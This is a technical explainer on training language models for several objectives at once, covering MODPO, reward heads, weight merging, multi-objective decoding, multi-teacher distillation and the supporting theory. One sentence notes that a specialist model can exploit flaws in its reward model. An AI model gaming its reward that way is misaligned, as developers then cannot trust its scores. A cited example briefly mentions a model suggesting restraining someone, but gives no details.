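w₁ is the weight on helpfulness and w₂ the weight on harmlessness. L is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and r is the answer's harmlessness reward. The plus and minus signs mark the answers that people found more and less helpful, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The second term is called the margin. Without it, and with w₁ = 1, the formula is the ordinary DPO loss.

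Suppose 88% of people find answer X more helpful than answer Y, which corresponds to a difference of 2 in the helpfulness reward. The harmlessness model scores X at −2 and Y at 1. With equal weights, the weighted sum differs by ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5, so the policy should favour Y. A policy trained with DPO on the helpfulness data alone would favour X. In MODPO the margin is −3, and the loss is lowest when 2β(L₊ − L₋) + 3 = 2. This gives β(L₊ − L₋) = −0.5, which equals the difference in the weighted sum.

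In theory, MODPO has the same best policy as multi-objective RLHF. It trains on a fixed dataset instead of generating answers during training, and Zhou and colleagues report that it needed about a third of the compute. The developer trains the reward models only once and reuses them for every weight setting, but must train a new policy for each setting.

The formula also divides by the weight on the objective with the preference data, so that weight can't be zero, and a very small one makes both terms very large. Another problem is that the answers in a fixed dataset resemble the policy's own answers less and less as training changes the policy. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason for generating new pairs throughout training.

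### Separate output heads

A head is the final layer that turns a model's internal representation of a text into an output. A reward model can have several heads that share the rest of the model, each producing the score for one objective, so a single pass gives all the scores. The heads are tiny. If the internal representation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-2-7B, each additional score needs about 4,096 parameters.

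Williams instead shared one model by adding a small adapter for each principle. In tests on GPT-2, the adapters worked as well as fully trained reward models and added almost nothing to the memory needed for single-objective training. Unlike heads, adapters can change the internal representation to suit each principle. But running a dozen adapters takes a dozen passes through the model, instead of the single pass needed for a dozen heads.

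A developer can also give the policy itself several heads, one for each objective. These heads are larger because each must produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each head has about 131 million parameters. This design is easiest to use when each request belongs to a known domain and needs only that domain's head. When several objectives apply to the same answer, the developer must combine the heads, and averaging their probabilities may work poorly. If one head gives a high probability to refusing and another to answering in full, sampling from the average is more likely to produce one of those two responses than a cautious but useful reply. Updates from different objectives can also still conflict in the layers that the heads share.

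### What each method trains, stores and needs

The table assumes that the reward models or automatic checks already exist, unless a method needs them after training.

| Method | Training | Storage | Each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF with fixed weights | One policy per weight setting | Every policy on offer | The policy trained for the closest weights |
| Weights in the prompt | One policy, with varied weights | One policy | Weights, written as text |
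| Weights in the adapter | One adapter, with varied weights | The original model and one adapter | Weights, inserted into each adapted layer |
| Reward-conditioned training | One policy, on scored answers | One policy and the range of each reward | A target score for each objective |
| Rejection sampling for users | None | One policy and all the scorers | Several answers, their scores, and weights or thresholds |
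| Rejection sampling for training data | One policy per selection rule | Every policy on offer | One answer from the chosen policy |
| MODPO | One policy per weight setting | Every policy on offer | The policy trained for the closest weights |
| Separate policy heads | A shared model with one head per objective | The shared model and all the heads | A choice of head, or a rule for combining them |

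## Combining separately trained specialists into one model

A developer can combine specialists by merging their parameters or by training one model to imitate them. The method affects how much of each specialist's ability the combined model keeps, and some methods work only if all the specialists were trained from the same starting model.

### Merging weights

Weight merging builds the new model by arithmetic on the specialists' parameters, with no further training. Its basic quantity is the task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined it as the specialist's parameters minus those of the starting model:

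τ = θ(specialist) − θ(start)

Each entry in a task vector is the amount, positive or negative, by which training changed one parameter. Adding the whole vector to the starting model gives back the specialist, and subtracting it tends to remove what the specialist learned. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

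The simplest way to merge *N* specialists is to average their parameters, which is the same as adding the average task vector to the starting model:

θ(merged) = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) ÷ N = θ(start) + (τ₁ + … + τₙ) ÷ N

The second form shows a drawback: every specialist's update shrinks to 1/*N* of its size. For example, if training changed a parameter by 0.6 in the coding specialist and left it unchanged in two other specialists, merging all three changes it by only 0.2.

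Rewarded Soups, a method that Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, designed for objectives that apply to the same answer, replaces the equal shares with adjustable ones:

θ(merged) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

where the λs sum to one. The developer trains one specialist per reward, then either uses the preference weights as the λs or tries several settings on validation prompts and keeps the best. Three objectives therefore need only three training runs, however many trade-offs users want.

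The method relies on linear mode connectivity, the property that any mix of the specialists' parameters scores at least as high on every reward as the same mix of their scores. For example, if two specialists score 8 and 2 for helpfulness, an equal mix of their parameters must score at least 5. This is not guaranteed in general, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, but it held in the experiments of Rame and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On two summarisation datasets, they measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for multi-objective RLHF, which took many more training runs.

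Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and scales the sum:

θ(merged) = θ(start) + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/*N* this is plain averaging, and with λ = 1 the merged model receives every update in full. Developers usually choose λ by testing values on validation data, because a large value preserves more of each specialist but also moves the model further from its starting point than any specialist went. When Wu and colleagues merged five 8-billion-parameter specialists, accuracy rose as they increased λ from 0.3 to 1.0, but the average response grew from 2,042 tokens to 7,334. Much of the extra length probably came from a long-reasoning mode that the prompt format was supposed to switch off. This mode appeared in almost no responses at small values of λ and in about 66% at the largest, so the researchers chose 0.6.

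In the original task arithmetic experiments on image classifiers, merging two specialists preserved 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of eight preserved 91.2%. The starting models had roughly 54% to 69% of the specialists' accuracy before fine-tuning, so merging preserved a smaller percentage of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning.

Adding task vectors also lets them cancel out when two specialists move the same parameter in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, addressed this with three steps:

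1. Trim each task vector by keeping the 20% of entries with the largest magnitude and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero entries with that sign, multiply the result by λ, and add it to the starting model.

Suppose three specialists have entries of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5 for one parameter after trimming. The total is 0.3, so the chosen sign is positive. TIES discards −0.5 and averages the other two entries, which gives 0.4, whereas plain averaging would give 0.1. TIES also leaves zeros out of the average, so a parameter that matters to only one specialist keeps its full change. The drawback in this example is that the merged model moves the parameter in the wrong direction for the third specialist.

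Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven tasks, individual specialists trimmed to the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as complete ones. Merging specialists still lowered scores. With the language model T5-large, the specialists averaged 88.8, while the merged model scored 59.6 with plain averaging and 76.9 with TIES. One model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. For the 4-billion-parameter specialists of Wu and colleagues, TIES did worse than task arithmetic, averaging 61.7 against 63.7.

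### Why the specialists must share a starting model

All these formulas combine the parameters position by position, so the specialists need the same architecture. A shared architecture is not enough, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections changes the list of parameters but not the function the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch are likely to put similar features in different positions, so averaging them blends unrelated units. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging networks with entirely separate training histories caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Specialists fine-tuned from one model inherit the same arrangement of units, and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters too little to disturb it.

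Specialists trained from the same starting model can still drift too far apart to merge well by averaging. Liang and colleagues merged six specialists that had each gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Plain averaging recovered 24.1% of the specialists' average gain, and TIES recovered 42.3%. To see why, the researchers moved the starting model's parameters gradually towards each specialist's and tested the model along the way. On business understanding, most of the improvement came early. On general reasoning and multi-step business tasks, scores rose little or fell until the parameters were close to the specialist's. Averaging the starting model with the six specialists included only a seventh of each task vector. The averaged model gained 74% of the specialist's improvement on business understanding but fell below the starting model on the other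 two capabilities.

Merging can do much better than this. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of specialists that handle images as well as text, a merge closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists. The researchers then started distillation from the merged model, as Liang and colleagues did in their full method.

### Mixing predictions at test time

Multi-objective decoding leaves the specialists' parameters alone and combines their predictions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, run every specialist on the prompt and the answer so far. For each possible next token, they raise each specialist's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results:

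score(token) = p₁(token)^w₁ × … × pₙ(token)^wₙ

The highest-scoring token becomes the next one in the answer, and the process repeats. This rule follows from the form of the best policy under a penalty for drift.

Multiplying the probabilities favours compromises more than averaging them does, because a token then needs reasonable support from every specialist with substantial weight to score well. Suppose a helpfulness specialist gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29 to tokens that begin a full answer, a refusal and a careful answer, and a harmlessness specialist gives 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29. Averaging gives the full answer and the refusal 0.355 each and the careful answer 0.29. With equal weights, multi-objective decoding scores them at about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.29, so it strongly favours the careful answer.

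In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks for the best way to keep someone quiet. One specialist briefly suggested distractions such as a fun activity, and the other described how to gag and restrain the person. An equal mix of the two specialists gave a more detailed list of harmless distractions, with separate suggestions for children and adults. In a test with three equally weighted objectives, mixing specialists with this method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than merging their parameters.

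Combining the specialists' token probabilities requires only that they share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so that the probabilities refer to the same choices. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one, which weight merging could not do. Users can also change how much each specialist counts with each request. But the combined policy still consists of several models, so the server must run all of them for every token. Training each specialist as a small adapter reduces the memory needed, but not the number of passes through the model.

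### Learning from the specialists' answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate others, its teachers. A simple form uses rejection sampling. The specialists answer prompts from their own domains, a checker or judge discards the bad answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. *MintAct* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, computers and websites, did this with four specialists. A judge model filtered their attempts and kept about 90,000 successful ones, with domain totals ranging from 7,000 for the web to 37,800 for phones. *MintAct* drew a quarter of the training examples from each domain so that phone data would not dominate.

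This approach needs nothing from a specialist except text. Its weakness is that the student trains on answers it did not write. In use, it must continue from its own words, including its own mistakes, and the filtered answers contain few examples of how to recover from those. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation addresses this by training on the student's answers. One step runs as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
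2. The prompt's domain selects the teacher, so a mathematics problem goes to the mathematics specialist.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It does not write an answer.
4. An update adjusts the student to reduce the reverse KL divergence from its probabilities to the teacher's, added up or averaged over the positions.

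The reverse KL divergence at one position is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token))

where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree on every token. Because each term is multiplied by the student's probability, the penalty is large when the student often chooses tokens that the teacher would almost never choose. It is much milder when the student ignores a good option that the teacher would also have used.

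Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. One student gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 34%, 33% and 33%. The reverse KL divergence is about 0.62 for the first student and 0.89 for the second, so minimising it favours the student that almost never picks B over the one that often picks C. Swapping the teacher and student in the formula gives the forward KL divergence, which is about 1.57 for the first student and 0.35 for the second. Fine-tuning on a teacher's unfiltered answers reduces the forward version, so it trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes distillation from twelve specialists, argues that developers transferring skills want the student to concentrate on the teacher's most confident choices. That concentration may be less desirable in creative writing,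 where variety matters.

Calculating the full sum requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model distilled from seven specialists using only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gave it 0.2, the log of their ratio is log(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.69. This is positive, so the update makes the token more probable. Over many samples, these single-token updates change the student in the same direction as the full divergence would. They are noisier but require computing and moving far less data.

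Both versions give the student a signal at every token, while a verifier usually gives one reward for a whole answer. This helps explain why distillation can be quick once the teachers exist. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first third of the training steps.

*Intern-Med* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, used on-policy distillation because it corrects the student in the situations it gets into, so early errors are less likely to compound. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't establish which form of distillation produces the better generalist. When Liang and colleagues combined widely separated specialists, fine-tuning on filtered answers recovered only 10.7% of the average gain and plain on-policy distillation recovered 30%, both less than TIES. Xie and colleagues found that when specialists stay close to the starting model,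 weight merging and carefully tuned fine-tuning can both recover most of the gain.

Answers from specialists can also be better training material than the student's own. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) saved the answers that specialists produced during reinforcement learning and later trained a student on the correct ones, in the original order. That student scored 57.6, while a student trained on its own correct answers scored 51.5. Both students used the same training rule, but the comparison did not include on-policy distillation from teachers. Reusing the saved answers also required no extra generation.

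### Why matching a teacher sets a ceiling

A student trained only to match its teachers has no signal to surpass them. The divergence is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's answer is right. If a teacher solved a problem in 40% of attempts and the student learned to solve it in 60%, the update would push the student back towards 40%. No verifier checks the answers, so the training signal contains no information about whether the student improved.

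A student can still score higher than a teacher. The student has one set of parameters for all domains, so training with a science teacher may improve its mathematics. It may also differ from a teacher in a way that happens to raise its score. But the training is not designed to produce such gains, and the students of Wu and colleagues averaged 0.6 points below their teachers at both model sizes.

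A developer can supply the missing signal by adding a reward for success. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309-billion-parameter model, describes an update that by default adds two numbers for each token:

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) + α × advantage from the outcome reward

The first term trains the student to match the teacher. The second term, scaled by α, makes every token in a successful answer more probable, even where the teacher would have written something else. The teacher's ability then no longer limits the training target, but the developer again needs a verifier or reward model for each domain.

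### Distillation by solving equations

Merging and distillation are closely related. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when specialists' parameters are close together, a weighted average of those parameters approximately minimises the distillation objective. For each parameter, the specialists whose predictions are most sensitive to it get the most weight. This suggests that a developer might compute most of the result for such specialists directly instead of training towards it.

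*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2026, does this one layer at a time. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector *x* by a matrix *W*. The method looks for a single matrix that reproduces each specialist's output on the inputs that this specialist receives. It minimises the sum, over the specialists *d*, of

the average of ‖Wx − W_d x‖² over the inputs x of specialist d

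This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = W(start) + (Δ₁G₁ + … + ΔₙGₙ)(G₁ + … + Gₙ)⁻¹

Δ is the layer's part of a specialist's task vector. *G* is the average of *x* times its own transpose. This matrix summarises which input directions the specialist uses and how strongly. In practice, the researchers adjust *G* slightly to keep the calculation stable.

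If two specialists receive the same kinds of input, the least-squares formula reduces to plain averaging. If their inputs lie in separate directions, it reproduces both specialists exactly, because the merged matrix can treat mathematics inputs as the mathematics specialist would and coding inputs as the coding specialist would. The formula therefore has to compromise between the specialists only where their inputs overlap, whereas task arithmetic applies both updates to every input.

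To collect the inputs, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics specialist and a coding specialist each answer 256 training problems. They kept 175 mathematics answers and 92 coding answers that were correct and complete. They then ran each specialist once over its own kept answers and recorded *G* for every layer. Solving one linear system per layer produced the new model. The whole process took about 10 GPU hours and used no gradient steps.

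The resulting generalist averaged 61.1% on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. The mathematics specialist averaged 59.8% and the coding specialist 53.6%. When each specialist is scored only on the benchmarks in its own field, the combined average is 62.8%, 1.8 points above the generalist. The starting model averaged 31.6%, so the generalist recovered about 94% of the specialists' gain.

It is less clear how much the linear solve contributed to this success. Task arithmetic did about as well on the three easier benchmarks used to compare the two methods. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the new method scored 34.2% when it used every answer, the same as task arithmetic. Nineteen of the mathematics specialist's answers had repeated endlessly until they reached the length limit, so they supplied a large share of the recorded inputs. Without them, the new method scored 40.0%,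 about level with the specialist's 39.2% in the same number format. With only 30 problems, chance could account for much of the improvement.

The method's name is also a little misleading, because "on-policy" here means that the specialists process their own answers, whereas ordinary on-policy distillation uses the student's. Using the student's answers instead gave AIME25 scores of 35.0% and 37.5%, depending on which model processed them.

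### Prerequisites, storage and compute

| Route | What the specialists must share | What else the developer needs | Work to combine them | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, task arithmetic or TIES | Starting model and architecture | Validation data, if tuning λ | Arithmetic on the parameters | One model |
| Rewarded Soups | Starting model and architecture | Preference weights or validation data | Arithmetic for each trade-off | One model per trade-off in use |
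| Multi-objective decoding | Tokenizer | Preference weights | None | Every specialist, at every token |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Nothing | Prompts and a checker or judge | Specialists' answers, then supervised training | One model |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | Tokenizer, in the usual form | Prompts labelled by domain | Student's answers, teachers' probabilities and training | One model |
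| Training-Free On-Policy Distillation | Starting model and architecture | Prompts and a filter for bad answers | A few hundred answers per specialist and one solve per layer | One model |

Merging existing specialists takes far less compute than distilling them into one model. Wu and colleagues merged their five 4-billion-parameter specialists in minutes, while distilling them took 741 GPU hours. Training the specialists had taken 5,220 GPU hours, and training one model on all five domains from the start took 3,042. A developer who already has the specialists can therefore try merging before committing to distillation.

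If the trade-off is fixed, the developer can delete the specialists after merging or distilling them. Rewarded Soups requires keeping them in storage because it merges them again whenever a user wants a new trade-off, although the server can load just the merged model. At 16 bits per parameter, five 7-billion-parameter specialists occupy about 70 gigabytes and one merged model occupies 14. On-policy distillation also requires access to all the specialist teachers during training, which becomes a practical problem with a dozen large ones.

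## What theory predicts about one model and many specialists

If a specialist has the highest possible score on its training objective, then by definition no generalist can beat it on that objective, provided that both models can represent the same policies and face the same prompts, reward and drift penalty. Generalists do sometimes beat specialists in practice, and under these conditions there are three possible explanations. The specialist may have had too little data, so that the best policy for its training prompts is not the best for new ones. Its training may have stopped short of the optimum. Or the test may measure something other than the training objective.

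Testing can differ from training in ways that are easy to overlook. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but researchers usually report only the reward or the accuracy. A generalist that drifts further can therefore beat a specialist on the reported score but do worse on the penalised reward. A flawed reward model has a similar effect, because a specialist is free to exploit the flaw, whereas a generalist's second reward may happen to penalise the same odd answers.

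The bound also applies to a policy that takes preference weights as input. At each setting of the weights, this policy can at best match one trained for that setting alone. Lee and colleagues call the largest shortfall over all settings ε, and point out that researchers can partly measure it. If the policy falls 0.2 short of a separately trained one at some setting, ε is at least 0.2. It could be larger, because the separately trained policy may also be imperfect and the shortfall may be greater at an untested setting.

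### The best policy under a drift penalty

With a drift penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. For one prompt, write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y and p(y) for the new policy's. Training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))

Now define a policy that multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward, with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one:

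p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the training objective leaves

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) ÷ p\*(y))

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from p to p\*, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So p\* is the unique optimum.

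The last line also shows that if the specialist is exactly p\*, a generalist p scores lower than it on the penalised objective by β times the KL divergence from p to p\*. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation minimises this same divergence, so with perfectly optimised teachers it would directly minimise the gaps between the generalist and the specialists.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the starting probability. A language model gives almost every answer some probability, but if that probability is one in a trillion, the policy will almost certainly never write the answer during training and so never receive its reward.

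For several objectives, suppose each specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same starting model and the same β. Specialist *i* then has probabilities proportional to p₀(y) × exp(rᵢ(y) ÷ β). Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiply the results:

p₁(y)^w₁ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ ∝ p₀(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) ÷ β)

The powers of p₀ combine into a single p₀ because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. The ideal generalist is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the ideal specialists, rescaled to sum to one.

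Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Their scores on objectives A and B are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1), the starting model chooses each a third of the time, and β is 0.25. For specialist A, the exponentials of score divided by β are e⁴, e^3.2 and e⁰, or about 54.6, 24.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities that specialist A chooses each answer, which are 68%, 31% and 1%.

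| Policy | Answer (1, 0) | Answer (0.8, 0.8) | Answer (0, 1) | Average A | Average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Specialist B | 1% | 31% | 68% | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Equal-weight optimum | 19% | 62% | 19% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each specialist picks the middle answer 31% of the time, but the equal-weight optimum picks it 62% of the time. As in multi-objective decoding, the geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities is higher for the middle answer (about 0.31 before rescaling) than for each extreme answer (about 0.09).

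On each objective, the generalist scores 0.24 lower in reward than the specialist, or 0.18 lower counting the drift penalty. Better training would not remove this gap, because it comes from compromising between the objectives. But a user who cares equally about both objectives is better off with the generalist. Sending each request to a randomly chosen specialist would average 0.59 on both objectives.

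A smaller penalty makes the specialists more extreme. At β = 0.05, each picks the middle answer about 2% of the time, while the equal-weight optimum picks it more than 99% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls the general pattern a "capability tax". As the penalty shrinks, a policy trained for one set of weights concentrates on the best answers for those weights and does worse than necessary under other weights, unless both sets favour the same answers.

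The geometric mean also becomes less reliable as the specialists become more extreme. Shi and colleagues show that if each specialist's log-probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most *L*, the combined policy's KL divergence from the true optimum is at most 2e^C × *L*, where *C* limits how far the ideal and actual specialists are from the starting model. With the ideal specialists' distances from the example, the multiplier 2e^C is about 4.8 at β = 0.25 and about 2,000 at β = 0.05. This is a worst case, but it shows that a formula that is exact for ideal specialists may be of little use for strongly trained ones. The formula also applies to whole answers, while decoding combines probabilities one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can lower performance.

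Zhong and colleagues show that adding a constant to one reward model's scores on a given prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. The scale of the scores still matters. They also show that when people agree on how to score each objective but weigh the objectives differently, training on their combined rewards gives the best policy for their average weights. If two-thirds of the judgements come from people who care only about helpfulness and the rest from people who care only about harmlessness, the policy is optimal for weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which neither group wants.

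### When a weighted sum can reach every trade-off

Multi-objective RLHF varies the weights on its objectives to trace a Pareto front, but some points on a front may not be the best choice for any weights. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies, with average scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle policy is on the front because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But if the weights sum to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.4, while at least one of the other policies always reaches 0.5 or more. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that, in general, weighted sums find only the convex part of a front, the part that bulges outwards.

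Mixing policies removes the dent. A policy that copies each extreme policy half the time scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, so the middle policy is no longer on the front. Zhong and colleagues use this argument to show that weighted sums reach the whole front if a model can represent every probability distribution over answers. A mixture's drift penalty is at most the average of the two policies' penalties, so its penalised score is at least the average of their scores. The proof treats the mixture's score as exactly equal to that average, but the conclusion still holds.

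The guarantee covers only average scores, though. Each answer from the mixture comes from one of the two extreme policies, so a developer who wants every answer to be acceptable on both objectives may prefer the middle policy despite its lower average. The Tchebycheff function, an alternative to a weighted sum, measures a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With equal weights and an ideal score of (1, 1), the largest unweighted shortfall is 0.6 for the middle policy and 1 for either extreme, so the middle policy is best by this measure.

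A single network can't necessarily represent every mixture. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the network is too small, using linear networks with one shared layer and a separate output head for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best score at once. The front is then a single point, and training with any positive task weights reaches it. The researchers note that the same holds for sufficiently wide non-linear networks.

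When the shared layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks compete for it. For three tasks and one unit, the achievable scores form four curved surfaces, and a balanced trade-off can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, which no weighting of the tasks can reach. With one unit, the Pareto front lies on a single surface only if reversing the signs of some of the tasks' ideal predictions can leave no negative inner products between them. For two tasks, reversing one sign is always enough, so an experiment with two objectives could miss the problem.

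It is hard to say which case a language model resembles. Full fine-tuning of billions of parameters probably provides ample capacity for a handful of domains, but a small adapter may not.

### Transfer as an inner product

The theory so far describes where training ends up. For a single small step, calculus gives the transfer between two objectives. Let g_A be the gradient of objective A, the direction in parameter space that raises its score fastest, and let g_B be the gradient of B. A step of size η along g_A changes B's score to

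J_B(θ + ηg_A) ≈ J_B(θ) + η × (g_A · g_B)

Transfer is positive if the inner product g_A · g_B is positive, and negative if the two gradients conflict.

Joint training can improve both objectives even when their gradients conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients are g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1), and the step size is 0.01. A step along g_A raises A by 0.05 and lowers B by 0.01. A step along the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), raises A by 0.04 and B by 0.01, so A improves more slowly than it would in a specialist. After the same number of steps, a generalist might therefore trail the specialist on A by a gap that would close with longer training.

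The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so from the same point and with the same step size, a training step on A affects B as much as a step on B affects A. But measured transfer is often lopsided. Differences in units or in the number and size of steps may explain some of this. The rest must come from the gradients changing as each run moves to different parameters.

The formula is least informative near an optimum. Once B has reached its highest score, its gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no transfer. But moving the model in any direction that matters to B then lowers B's score, by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. Training on A after finishing B can therefore damage B even though their gradients don't conflict. Mixed training partly protects against this, because B's gradient stops being zero as soon as its score falls.

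Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, tested whether gradient conflict predicts damage when a language model trains on several domains. The two domains' gradients were aligned in nine of 16 trials, but some of those trials still showed substantial damage after the next update. They also measured how far one update raised the probabilities of tokens that the previous update had lowered. This measure's correlation with later damage was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69), compared with −0.19 and −0.22 for two measures that used gradients at a single point.

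The results give reason to doubt that a single gradient measurement can forecast transfer. They support the proposed replacement, which uses the changes left by the previous update, less strongly. Those changes scored 0.567 at identifying which individual tokens would rebound, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why pooled data should help small objectives most

Hu and colleagues describe the usual argument for training on several tasks together. If the tasks need similar internal features, the model can learn those features from all the data, as if each task had a larger sample. But the tasks are never identical, so data from one task slightly biases what the model learns for another.

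A simple estimation problem shows when sharing data across objectives helps more than it hurts. Suppose a model must estimate one number for each objective, and each example gives a noisy reading of that number with variance 1. The numbers for two objectives differ by 0.1. A specialist averages only the readings for its own objective, while a generalist averages all the readings. The expected squared error is the variance of the average plus the square of any bias.

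| Examples for A and B | Specialist's error on A | Generalist's error on A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 and 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

When A has 10 examples, pooling with B's data helps A a great deal, even though most of the pooled data are slightly wrong for it. B loses almost nothing, as the second row shows with the roles reversed. When both objectives have 1,000 examples, pooling triples the error. With equal numbers of examples, pooling breaks even at 200 each. The hardest molecule task of Dey and colleagues, which had few examples and many related tasks, loosely resembles the first row.

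A real generalist can do better than this one because the prompt usually indicates which objective applies, so the model can learn separate behaviour for each. As far as its capacity allows, it can reuse what it learns across objectives and still behave differently where they differ.

Reinforcement learning may be limited by the number of successful attempts rather than the number of prompts. If every answer in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a success. If training on another domain raises the success rate to 5%, about 34% do. Even a little positive transfer could therefore help a model develop a specialist-level skill, mostly on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

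### Why merging needs nearly linear models

Weight merging averages parameters, while the formula for the best compromise averages log-probabilities. The two agree only if the model's outputs change almost linearly between the specialists. Rame and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion. Write f(θ) for the model's raw output scores for the next token, and expand f around the merged parameters. The first-order terms for the two specialists point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving

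f((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≈ (1 − λ)f(θ₁) + λf(θ₂)

with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. Since averaging raw output scores is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the token probabilities, merging two nearby specialists approximates multi-objective decoding at the cost of running one model.

The same researchers calculated how much a merge can lose when each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist's parameters. If each reward has the same curvature in every direction, the best policy for any weighted sum of the rewards is exactly a weighted average of the specialists. The weights in that average depend on curvature as well as preference. If two rewards are equally preferred but one is twice as sensitive to parameter changes, its specialist needs twice the weight of the other.

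A merge can lose reward when the curvatures differ from one parameter to another, because it applies the same mix to all of them. Let *M* be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter. With equal weights, and if each reward would drop by the same amount when one specialist replaced the other, the merge loses at most 2.8% of that amount when *M* is 2 and at most 17% when *M* is 10. Rame and colleagues expect merging to work less well for strongly opposed rewards, because they push the specialists further apart and make the curvatures less alike.

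Averaging can also reduce random variation between training runs. Rame and colleagues suggest this is one reason their merged models sometimes beat multi-objective RLHF.

Shi and colleagues prove that, without the assumption of closeness, the best policy for a weighted sum need not be among the possible merges. They also give an extreme example using attention layers, which relate tokens to one another in a language model. Such a layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves its behaviour unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero. Such a reversal, like a different order of units, is unlikely between specialists fine-tuned from one model.

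### Asking for scores that the data lack

Reward-conditioned training learns from examples which answers go with which scores. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

p(y | scores s) = p(y) × p(s | y) ÷ p(s)

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y in the training data for the prompt, p(s | y) is the probability that this answer gets scores s, and p(s) is the share of answers with those scores. If the scorers always give the same answer the same scores, p(s | y) is either 1 or 0, and the formula amounts to keeping only the answers with the requested scores.

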